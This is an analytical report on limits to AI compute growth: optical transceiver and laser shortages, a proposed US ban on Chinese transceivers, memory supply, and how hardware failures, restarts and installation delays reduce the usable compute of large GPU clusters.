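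Continuous checks look worthwhile on the largest clusters. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with an incident every 19 hours, stopping for an hour each time would take up about 5% of the clock time, compared with 0.86% for AEGIS. The comparison is rough, because most incidents don't stop a job and a job with AEGIS must still restart after a confirmed error.

Late detection also makes recovery harder, because training has to return to a checkpoint from before the first error. Checkpoints that the system keeps in host memory and replaces after every step would already contain the corrupted weights. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault visible on one step in 10,000 can spoil ten or more checkpoints before engineers notice it. Operators therefore have to keep older checkpoints on disk, even if they never need them after an ordinary crash.

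## Which parts other than accelerators are in short supply?

In 2026, the best-documented shortage outside accelerators was of optical components, particularly the lasers inside transceivers. Suppliers reported that they could not fill their orders, but there is much less evidence that the shortage delayed whole clusters.

### How many transceivers a cluster needs

A fibre link needs a transceiver at each end. In a full-bandwidth network, every tier must be able to carry all the data the NICs can send. A cluster with N NICs therefore needs N links between the NICs and the bottom switches and another N between each tier and the next. With t tiers, the total is

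2 × t × N

transceivers, or four per NIC with two tiers and six with three. The table shows the totals for 100,000 GPUs with one NIC each.

| Network for 100,000 GPUs | Transceivers |
|---|---|
| Two tiers, full bandwidth | 400,000 |
| Three tiers, full bandwidth | 600,000 |
| Three tiers, 1:2.8 oversubscription at the top | about 471,000 |
| Three tiers, 1:7 oversubscription at the top | about 429,000 |
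| Three tiers, full bandwidth, copper cables to the bottom switches | 400,000 |

The oversubscribed rows use the ratios of Meta's newer network and its Llama 3 network, but exclude the links between buildings. All the counts assume one full-speed port per transceiver, so using modules that serve two ports would lower the counts. The multi-plane design described earlier needs only two tiers for 100,000 GPUs, which saves about a third of the transceivers.

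Copper cables need no transceivers, but at these speeds they work only over a few metres. They also carry the NVLink traffic inside racks like Beam's, where each GPU has 18 times as much bandwidth as its NIC provides. Replacing that copper with optical links at the NIC's port speed would add 36 transceivers per GPU, six times as many as a three-tier network needs. If scale-up domains extend beyond copper's range, demand for optical parts could grow much faster than the number of GPUs.

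### From indium phosphide to a working link

The transceiver supply chain starts with wafers of indium phosphide (InP), a compound semiconductor. Laser makers grow thin layers of related materials on a wafer, etch lasers into them and cut the wafer into chips. Module makers then combine the lasers with light detectors, lenses and a digital signal processor (DSP), which cleans up the signal. Operators plug the finished transceivers into switches and NICs.

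Silicon would be a cheaper material, but it hardly emits light. An electron in a semiconductor gives up energy when it drops to a lower energy band. In InP, it can release this energy directly as a photon. In silicon, the electron's momentum also has to change, and a photon carries too little momentum to make up the difference. The crystal has to vibrate in the right way at the same moment, which rarely happens, so nearly all the energy turns into heat.

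Silicon chips can guide, split and modulate light from another source. The silicon-based optical products of NVIDIA, Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco all need indium phosphide (InP) lasers, according to the Chinese journalist 许 in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻*. Some short links use gallium arsenide lasers instead, so not every transceiver depends on InP.

Indium phosphide (InP) is harder to produce in volume than silicon. Most manufacturers still use wafers 2 to 4 inches across, while advanced silicon factories use 12-inch wafers. A 4-inch wafer has a ninth of the area of a 12-inch one. Coherent, an American laser maker, is moving to 6-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of 4-inch ones.

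Fast transceivers use two main kinds of InP laser. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) has a laser and a modulator on one chip. The laser stays on, and the modulator changes how much of its light gets through. A continuous-wave distributed-feedback (CW-DFB) laser only supplies steady light, which a separate silicon chip modulates.

A few companies make most of these lasers. Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers* reports estimates from the research firm TrendForce that Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric have about 72% of the EML market, and that Broadcom and Sumitomo Electric have the most capacity for CW-DFB lasers. TrendForce expected the industry's combined capacity to double in 2026, to about 50.7 million lasers a month, while NVIDIA, Google and Meta reserved capacity in advance.

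The forecast laser capacity is large compared with the needs of one cluster. An EML transceiver needs one laser per lane, so an 800 Gb/s module with eight lanes contains eight. The 600,000 modules in a three-tier network would contain 4.8 million lasers, which is just under three days of the forecast capacity. A full year's capacity would be enough for about 12.7 million GPUs.

But capacity includes defective chips, and ordinary data centres also buy lasers. The newest transceivers need the fastest types of laser, which older production lines may not be able to make. The forecast doesn't disprove the shortage, but it suggests the problem is the combined demand of many buyers for particular products rather than the size of any one cluster.

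### How far supply fell behind demand

In July 2026, Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, warned that the indium phosphide (InP) shortage would become worse than the memory chip shortage. James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, puts the company's shortfall at 30% of customer demand. Lumentum already had five InP factories, but 许 reports that the shortfall had grown since the previous quarter.

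By October, Hurlston was describing a longer shortage. *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年* (张) reports from a Bloomberg interview that Lumentum had sold out its production until early 2029. The company could not meet about 70% of demand for some products before the next year, and it expected a 30% gap for others until 2028. Hurlston estimated that new capacity takes three to five years to build. Expanding an existing plant can be faster, though. Lumentum had increased the capacity of its main factory near Tokyo twelvefold in two years. In late November, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described InP supply as tightly constrained.

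Transceiver makers reported similar trouble. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *GPU는 쌓이는데 연결할 게 없어…AI 시대 귀해진 '광통신'*, cites Applied Optoelectronics, an American company whose customers wanted 20–40% more than it could supply. Applied Optoelectronics and Lumentum use different baselines. Demand 20–40% above supply means that supply is 17–29% below demand, which is a smaller gap than Lumentum's.

One customer ordered more than $200 million of 1.6 Tb/s transceivers from Applied Optoelectronics and wanted all of them in the fourth quarter. Because it lacked components, the company could commit to only $70–80 million in that period, or at most 40% of the order. It planned to increase its capacity from about 200,000 transceivers a month to 650,000 by the end of the year. Even at the higher rate, one large three-tier network would use nearly a month of its production.

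These companies benefit when investors and customers believe in a shortage, because that belief supports higher prices and encourages buyers to sign long contracts or help pay for factories. Hurlston told Bloomberg that large cloud companies were willing to fund new capacity. Customers who fear a shortage may also order the same parts from several suppliers, which makes demand look larger than it is. "Sold out" can mean only that a company has promised its output to customers, including the developers of the largest clusters.

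NVIDIA's investments are better evidence of a shortage. In March 2026, it invested $2 billion each in the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent. The investments could also earn a profit if the companies grow, but NVIDIA would have had less reason to make them if lasers were easy to buy. Cignal AI (2026), a research firm that follows the optical industry, estimates that worldwide revenue from optical components for data communication doubled in a year, to $7.7 billion in the first quarter. Production was therefore expanding, and the shortage arose because demand grew faster.

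### What co-packaged optics changes

On an ordinary switch, electrical signals travel from the switch chip across a circuit board to transceivers at the front of the machine. Co-packaged optics (CPO) places the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. This makes the electrical path much shorter, so the signal needs less power and less processing. Many designs keep the lasers in a separate plug-in module, away from the chip's heat, and bring their light in through fibres. Technicians can then replace a failed laser without replacing the switch.

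CPO still needs InP lasers. Each one can supply several channels, and NVIDIA claims that its CPO switches need only a quarter as many lasers per port as switches with ordinary transceivers. If the NICs keep ordinary transceivers, the saving for the whole network is smaller. In a three-tier network, one of the six link ends per GPU is at the NIC and five are at switches. CPO would therefore reduce the number of lasers to

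(1 + 5/4) / 6 = 37.5%

of the original number. The saving in InP could be smaller still, because CPO uses high-power lasers that are harder to make. NVIDIA's estimates of the power savings also vary. 许 gives 3.5 times the efficiency of an equivalent switch with pluggable transceivers, while 半导体产业纵横's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* gives five times.

CPO has a larger effect on the number of transceivers. In the same example, the cluster would need 100,000 separate modules instead of 600,000. Some of the assembly work would move from module makers to companies that package chips. But CPO can't have relieved the 2026 shortage much, because NVIDIA didn't plan to release its Ethernet switches with CPO until the second half of that year.

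Near-packaged optics (NPO) is an intermediate design that puts the optical parts beside the chip's package. Google ordered 12 million NPO modules in April 2026 for several generations of TPU clusters, according to 半导体产业纵横. The Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink won the whole order, so NPO doesn't necessarily make cluster builders less dependent on Chinese suppliers.

### The proposed US ban on new Chinese transceivers

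Chinese companies make most of the world's transceivers. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) puts their share at about two-thirds of units, and Cignal AI puts it at about 60% of revenue from optical components for data communication. For the fastest transceivers, at 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s, the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *禁令”传闻下的光模块巨震* (2026) puts their share above 70%.

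*Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (Reuters, August 2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Officials wanted to prevent Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting data centres. They hoped to publish the ban before the end of the year, but the sources said the FCC could still change or abandon it.

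The FCC had not announced a ban by 2 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026). It would probably do so by adding transceivers to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC can add equipment only after a national security body determines that it poses such a risk.

Later that month, several news outlets reported that transceivers had escaped FCC restrictions (Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*; 권, 2026, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*). These reports concerned a final rule that is separate from the draft ban, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (FCC, 2026), which the commission adopted on 22 July, two weeks before Reuters revealed the draft. The rule restricts devices that contain certain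 components from companies already on the Covered List, and the leading Chinese transceiver makers were not on that list. The reports therefore don't show that the government had dropped the ban, which was still only a proposal as of mid-September.

TrendForce considers it unclear whether a company's nationality, its place on the Covered List or the location of its factories would make a transceiver Chinese, as the trade publication I-Connect007 reports. The effect of a ban would depend heavily on this definition:

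| Possible definition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| New models made in China | Limited, if Chinese companies can supply US customers from factories elsewhere |
| New models from Chinese companies, wherever they make them | Severe, because these companies have about half the world's manufacturing capacity |
| New models made anywhere outside the United States | Also affects American designs that other countries assemble, unless the government grants exceptions |

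Innolight, the largest transceiver manufacturer, has factories in Southeast Asia. 半导体产业纵横 reports that the leading Chinese companies' overseas plants could already meet US demand in 2025. The FCC's recent restrictions on drones, routers, power inverters and robots cover foreign production in general, and Arnold & Porter expects a transceiver ban to do the same. Cignal AI instead reads the Reuters report as pointing to a ban on particular companies. Under the earlier FCC restrictions, manufacturers could apply for temporary approval while they moved production to the United States.

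Other suppliers could not quickly replace the Chinese companies. Cignal AI puts Innolight's revenue from these components at $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 34% of the world market. Applied Optoelectronics took in $81 million, about a thirtieth as much. Because most advanced lasers already come from outside China, Cignal AI expects assembly, testing and customer approval of new production lines to be the main constraint under a ban. Other analysts cited by 第一财经 attribute the existing shortage to scarce materials and chips. These views can both be right, because missing components limited Applied Optoelectronics in 2026 and a ban would also remove assembly capacity.

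If the restriction covered only new transceiver models, it would have less effect at first because operators could keep buying existing ones. But manufacturers often revise their products to cut costs, and the FCC might treat a revised transceiver as new. The 1.6 Tb/s generation is still recent and likely to go through many revisions.

Cignal AI doubts that the ban will take effect or that transceivers pose a real security risk. It argues that they only convert signals, have no outside management connection, and often carry encrypted data. Encryption would keep a compromised transceiver from exposing the data but not from failing on command, which is one of the disruptions officials fear. China could retaliate against a ban by restricting materials that American laser makers need. Counterpoint Research points out that Chinese module makers depend in turn on American DSPs and on lasers from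 American and Japanese companies.

### Memory, storage and host processors

A 100,000-GPU cluster with 12,500 hosts like those in K2-Horizon, each with two processors and 1.6 TB of memory, needs 25,000 processors and 20 PB of memory. Server memory and HBM are both made of DRAM chips, so they compete for manufacturing capacity.

Memory makers reported shortages before Lumentum did. In October 2025, SK Hynix announced that it had sold all the DRAM and flash memory it would make in 2026. In December, Micron decided to stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers. Western Digital told investors in January 2026 that it had sold nearly all the hard disks it could make that year, and Intel said it could not meet demand for server processors.

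These statements are about a year old and come from companies that profit from scarcity. They show that supply was tight at the start of 2026, but not which part is scarcest now. Micron's decision also suggests that consumers might run short before the large companies that build AI clusters.

Since May 2026, the FCC has granted one-year waivers that let companies replace components in approved consumer routers because of unavoidable shortages. AT&T and a trade association for internet providers were among those that asked for them. The waivers show that shortages had affected ordinary network equipment, but they are weak evidence about AI clusters.

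Operators could train with less host memory, but they would have less room for the in-memory checkpoints and file caches described earlier. They might then have to reload checkpoints from shared storage, which would lengthen restarts. Storage needs depend more on what the operator keeps. At 4.9 TB each, 500 checkpoints of Llama 3 405B take up about 2.5 PB, and deleting old ones frees space without slowing training.

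### Higher prices and delayed clusters

A shortage can raise a cluster's cost without delaying it. Suppose transceivers account for half of the $7,500 per NIC that DeepSeek's engineers estimated for a three-tier network, and their price doubles. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with one NIC each would then cost $375 million more. If each GPU is worth $2 an hour to its operator, leaving all of them idle for a month costs $144 million. Paying double would therefore be better than waiting more than about two and a half months.

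Paying more doesn't help if suppliers have no parts to sell, but an operator with too few transceivers can also change the network. Suppose it needs 600,000 for three full-bandwidth tiers and receives 30% fewer, or 420,000. It has at least three options:

- It can connect 70,000 GPUs at full bandwidth and leave 30,000 idle.
- It can connect all 100,000 GPUs but give the top tier only a tenth of its full bandwidth.
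- It can use copper between the NICs and the bottom switches, which reduces the need to 400,000 and keeps full bandwidth.

The second option comes close to the Llama 3 network, which had a seventh of full bandwidth at its top layer. Training methods that keep most traffic within small groups of GPUs would reduce the loss. The third option doesn't reduce bandwidth, but the GPUs must be close enough to their switches for copper cables. An operator can plan for this before ordering the racks, but changing the layout after the equipment arrives would be much harder. An unexpected shortage late in construction is therefore more likely to cause a delay than one known years ahead.

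Forecasts of delays are common. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, warns that a US ban on Chinese transceivers could delay clusters and leave GPUs stranded. The headline of 권's article on Applied Optoelectronics describes GPUs piling up with nothing to connect them, but the article gives no example of a cluster where this happened. The closest documented case is a $200 million order placed with the company, which was expected to deliver less than half of it on time. This delay may not have held up a cluster, because the customer may have had other suppliers, spare stock or buildings that were not ready either.

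## How much usable compute does each new machine add?

Even an operator that has received every part gets much less from a new machine than its peak speed suggests. The losses described so far multiply:

usable compute = installed accelerators × share in service × effective training time × MFU.

The share in service excludes accelerators that are waiting for tests, under repair or idle as spares. Stops and repeated work lower effective training time, and slowdowns in a running job lower MFU. The result is the number of accelerators that would do the same work if they ran at peak speed and never stopped.

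The training run used 6,144 of the Beam cluster's 6,912 installed GPUs (89%). Effective training time was 77% and MFU was 18%, so the run used about 12% of the installed GPUs' peak compute, equivalent to about 850 GPUs running at full speed around the clock.

Each loss should count only once. If Reflection counted the slow warm-up after restarts as lost time instead of lower MFU, MFU would rise from 18% to 21% and effective training time would fall from 77% to about 66%. The product would still be about 14%. Multiplying 77% by 21% would leave the loss out, and multiplying 66% by 18% would count it twice.

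### From 32,000 to 100,000 GPUs

Meta's figures show how much output a larger cluster can lose. Salpekar and colleagues describe a job on 32,000 GPUs with an effective training time of 95–97%. The table compares the midpoint, 96%, with the estimates for 100,000 GPUs from earlier sections. FT-HSDP is Meta's method for keeping the other replicas running while one recovers.

| GPUs | Recovery method | Time between failures | Effective training time | Equivalent GPUs that never stop | Gain per added GPU |
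|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | whole job restarts | 2.6 hours | 96% | 31,000 | – |
| 100,000 | whole job restarts | 18 minutes | 44% | 44,000 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | FT-HSDP | 18 minutes | 80% | 80,000 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | whole job restarts | 50 minutes | 80% | 80,000 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | FT-HSDP | 50 minutes | 93% | 93,000 | 0.92 |

If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, roughly tripling the hardware therefore multiplies output by about 1.4 with conventional restarts and 2.6 with FT-HSDP. At the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, which implies a failure every 50 minutes, the multiples are 2.6 and 3.0. The failure rate matters as much as the recovery method here, and it is less certain.

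All these figures hold MFU and the share in service fixed, which seems reasonable for MFU. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that MFU for Llama 3 405B stayed near 54% in 16-bit arithmetic as a test cluster grew from 576 to 2,304 H100s. For the smaller Llama 3 70B in eight-bit arithmetic, MFU fell from 38.1% on 64 GPUs to 35.5% on 2,048. Meta reached 41% on 16,000 GPUs. Its full-scale test of FT-HSDP ran at 450 trillion operations per second per GPU, about 45% of an H100's 16-bit peak. The models and software differ too much to isolate the effect of cluster size, but MFU doesn't appear to fall sharply on larger clusters.

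MFU can also rise without new machines. During 2024, newer versions of NVIDIA's software raised it from 34% to 54% in a GPT-3 benchmark on 128 H100s, which added as much output as 57% more GPUs would have. MFU can differ between clusters with the same GPU. Patel and Nishball found that one of Google's older H100 cloud systems had an MFU 10% below average for models like Llama 70B, and 15–20% below for a mixture-of-experts model.

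### What one more server adds

The gains in the table are averages over 68,000 added GPUs, and the last servers add less than the first. Each new server in a synchronous job does its share of the work, but when it fails, all the other servers in the job have to stop too.

Suppose a cluster of 12,500 servers has a failure every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to restart. Each server then fails once every 225,000 minutes, or 156 days. In that time, its eight GPUs could do 1.8 million GPU-minutes of work, but failures of other servers stop them for ten minutes out of every 18, leaving 800,000. The server's own failure stops all 100,000 GPUs in the cluster for ten minutes, which loses 1 million GPU-minutes, slightly more than the server contributed.

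This calculation assumes that failures are evenly spaced. If they come at random, some happen during a restart already under way and waste less time. The job then makes progress whenever there has been no failure in the last ten minutes, which is e^(−10/18), or 57%, of the time. A new server would add about a quarter of its own capacity.

If failures occurred evenly every 50 minutes, a new server would add 60% of its capacity, or 86% with FT-HSDP. These estimates hold restart time constant, but Meta found that restarts take longer on larger clusters.

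### Inference and reinforcement learning

Work that accelerators can do in separate groups loses far less. Suppose one accelerator causes a failure every K minutes on average, and each failure stops a group of g accelerators for R minutes. The group has a failure every K/g minutes, so it loses a share

gR/K

of its time. The size of the whole cluster doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more groups doesn't slow the existing ones.

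Inference, or running a trained model for users, works this way. An operator runs many copies of the model, called instances, and each serves its own requests. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment of DeepSeek V3 that needed at least 320 GPUs to generate text. At the higher failure rate above, K is 1.8 million minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, such an instance would lose 320 × 10 / 1,800,000, or 0.18%, of its time, compared with 56% for a synchronous job on 100,000 GPUs.

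Inference also has less to recover. The weights don't change, so it has no checkpoints to save and no training steps to repeat. But a single failure can still halt a whole instance, and users notice even a one-minute wait.

Li and colleagues built ReviveMoE for Huawei's cloud to shorten this wait. When an accelerator fails, ReviveMoE moves its requests to healthy ones. The host's memory still holds each user's prompt and the text generated so far, so another accelerator can process both as one new prompt and continue from there. ReviveMoE then rebuilds the communication group without the failed accelerator. If that accelerator held the only copy of some experts, the software can load them from disk onto another one or let the model run without them. Losing one in 32 of DeepSeek V3's experts hardly reduced its accuracy.

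Recovery took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for restarting an instance on 80 accelerators. When a chip had to load missing experts from disk, the method cut recovery time by only 36.6%. The method covers the failure of a single accelerator, not the loss of several hosts or part of the network.

Reinforcement learning falls between inference and pretraining. The model generates many attempts at a task, software scores them, and a training job uses the scores to update the weights. The attempts are independent, so separate instances of the model can generate them, but the updates usually need synchronous training.

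Suppose 80,000 GPUs generate attempts and 20,000 train. At the higher rate, the training group has a failure every 90 minutes. If each restart takes ten minutes, the group loses 11% of its time. The other GPUs can keep generating during restarts if the method tolerates attempts from slightly outdated weights. The whole cluster would then lose a little over 2% of its GPU time. If the generating GPUs had to wait for every update, it would lose at least 11%. A very long attempt can also delay all the other GPUs in such a system, much as a straggler does in pretraining.

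### From delivery to first use

A new machine adds no usable compute until it is in service. Technicians first install the racks and connect power, cooling and network cables. They update the firmware so that similar parts run the same version. A burn-in is meant to make weak parts fail before a job depends on them. Acceptance tests then compare the cluster's speed with agreed values. According to Patel and Nishball, NVIDIA publishes reference results from one of its own H100 clusters, and customers can use these results when they negotiate contracts with cloud companies.

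Burn-in doesn't catch every weak part, so new clusters still tend to fail more often at first. Epoch AI attributes these early failures to manufacturing flaws and installation mistakes. If a new 100,000-GPU cluster failed twice as often as Meta's mature one, it would have a failure every 25 minutes instead of every 50. With ten-minute restarts, effective training time would be 60% instead of 80%.

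Cloud companies call the interval between delivery and service "dock-to-live" time. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had cut this time for new GPUs in its largest regions by nearly 50% in a year. In April, Microsoft had reported a cut of nearly 20% since January. It gave no number of days in either case, so the length of the remaining delay is unknown.

The delay matters more when a company is growing quickly, because new machines make up more of its fleet. If the fleet grows by a factor of G each year and every machine waits d days, the share in service is

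G^(−d/365).

Microsoft expects to double its capacity in two years, so G is about 1.41. At that rate, a 60-day wait would keep 5.5% of the fleet out of service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the compute of leading AI developers will grow about fourfold in 2026. At that rate, a 60-day wait would keep 20% out of service, and halving the wait would increase the working fleet by 12%.

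Most published schedules for large sites cover construction, not the time needed to get delivered machines working. Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin came online in April 2026, six weeks early. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two years from the start of construction to a planned 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene, and four to five years for Meta's Hyperion site. These periods are much longer than any plausible burn-in, but they don't show how long the first large job took to start.

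Even on a finished cluster, operators have to ramp up large jobs slowly to avoid destabilising the power grid, according to Araujo and colleagues.

### How the GB200 NVL72 became usable for large runs

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is an example of a machine that can be used for some work before it is reliable enough for the largest jobs. The rack joins 72 GPUs through a copper backplane, a set of cables and connectors that carries NVLink traffic between hosts. It therefore has many more connections that can fail than the earlier eight-GPU servers.

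In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on these racks. Developers still used H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs for their largest models. The copper backplane was unreliable even after an extensive burn-in, and operators complained that the tools for diagnosing its faults were poor. Patel and Nishball called for better tools and stricter acceptance tests before delivery. But they considered the launch only slightly slower than earlier generations' and expected considerable progress by the end of the year.

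Lower reliability also raises the speedup a new GPU needs to justify its cost. A GB200 GPU cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying. If its effective training time were 80% and the H100's were 96%, it would need to be at least 1.92 times as fast.

According to NVIDIA, OpenAI used both older Hopper GPUs and GB200 NVL72 racks for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, entirely on GB200 NVL72 racks. Neowin's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI's announcement to the same effect. Neither source states how many GPUs the training used or whether it included pretraining from the beginning.

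The clearest evidence came in May 2026, when Araujo and colleagues described production pretraining on 50,000 GPUs in a GB200 cluster and another job on 75,000. They don't name the rack, but GB200 GPUs usually come in NVL72 racks. They also don't date the jobs, so the largest runs became possible within about nine months of the August report, and perhaps much sooner.

It is less clear what solved the problem. MRC handles failures between racks and has no effect on the copper inside them. Better parts, firmware or tests could have helped, as could spare hosts in each rack like those in the Beam cluster. Araujo and colleagues mention that operators can easily remove failed nodes from running jobs. The jobs show that large runs work on this hardware, but we can't tell how much of its capacity is lost because Araujo and colleagues don't give the effective training time.

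Reflection's run suggests that the losses could still be considerable. It used the newer GB300 in racks of 72 and had the highest interruption rate of the seven records compared earlier, although that rate includes every kind of interruption.

NVIDIA's next large rack, Kyber, will hold 144 GPU packages and replace the cables with a rigid circuit board. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* reported in July 2026 that the rack was more than 12 months late. If NVIDIA sells the same chips in smaller racks, the delay would limit how many GPUs can share the fastest links but might not reduce how many GPUs customers receive.

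### What sets the pace?

Some people in the industry argue that networks and reliability increasingly limit AI computing. Others accept that both require money and engineering time, but think the supply of accelerators, power or buildings sets the limit.

OpenAI takes a version of the first view in its announcement of MRC, arguing that network design increasingly determines how much of the available compute a developer can use. It calls synchronous training a "failure amplifier" because one broken link can affect the whole job. Meta's estimate of 44% supports this argument for conventional restarts on very large clusters. But OpenAI was promoting a protocol it had helped design, and its claim is about the share of installed compute that is usable, not how quickly companies can install more.

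TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Face a Networking Bottleneck as GPU Clusters Grow* (2026) suggests that the next shortage may be inside the network. Its main evidence is that sales of Ethernet switches for AI clusters more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026. This shows strong demand, but it also shows that suppliers could deliver many more switches than before. The article also cites Broadcom's new switch chip, which has twice the capacity of those in OpenAI's network. If operators split it into 1,024 ports of 100 Gb/s, the two-tier design described earlier could connect 524,288 GPUs instead of 131,072.

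The laser shortage is better evidence for the first view, because new laser factories could take about as long to build as Meta's Hyperion site. But there is little evidence so far that the shortage has delayed whole clusters.

Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis holds the second view. In a March 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he names logic chips, memory and power as the bottlenecks. Patel also co-wrote the report on the GB200's faulty backplane, so he knew about such problems when he left networks and reliability off the list. Memory is partly an exception because hosts need DRAM too, but the HBM in accelerators competes for the same factories.

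TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* gives more direct evidence, quoting Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked power and "warm shells", meaning buildings ready for computers. Faster networks or better checkpoints would not have put those chips to work. His statement describes one company at one time, and it conflicts with Patel's view that chips are also scarce. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, by upcurious, reports that TSMC's capacity for packaging AI chips with HBM was sold out through 2026. People who hold the second view therefore disagree about which shortage is worst.

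Epoch AI argues that hardware failures won't limit scaling, and suggests running low-priority work on spare machines until a job needs them. But it acknowledges that much engineering work remains, and its main formula leaves out restart times.

Microsoft's results give some support to both sides. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in July 2026 that faster installation had helped Azure, the company's cloud service, grow more than expected, because customers quickly bought the extra capacity. Start-up time therefore affects how much compute is available in a given quarter. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, reports that in October Azure's growth rose from 43% to more than 48%, although some outside providers were late, but doesn't explain whether those providers lacked network parts, power, buildings or something else.

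Cutting a month from installation also helps only once. It brings every later delivery forward by a month, but the fleet then grows at the same rate as before. A lasting shortage of chips or power, by contrast, lowers the growth rate.

Lower effective training time can be converted into a delay in the same way. For a developer whose compute grows fourfold each year, a fall from 96% to 80% is equivalent to losing about seven weeks of growth, and a fall from 96% to 44% is equivalent to losing nearly seven months. Both figures apply to a developer that uses all its machines for one synchronous job. The loss is smaller if the developer runs separate jobs or does more inference.

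Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Problems with networks, storage and hosts have evidently not prevented this growth, though they may have slowed it. Power capacity doesn't measure effective training time or MFU, so it can't show whether usable compute has grown as quickly.
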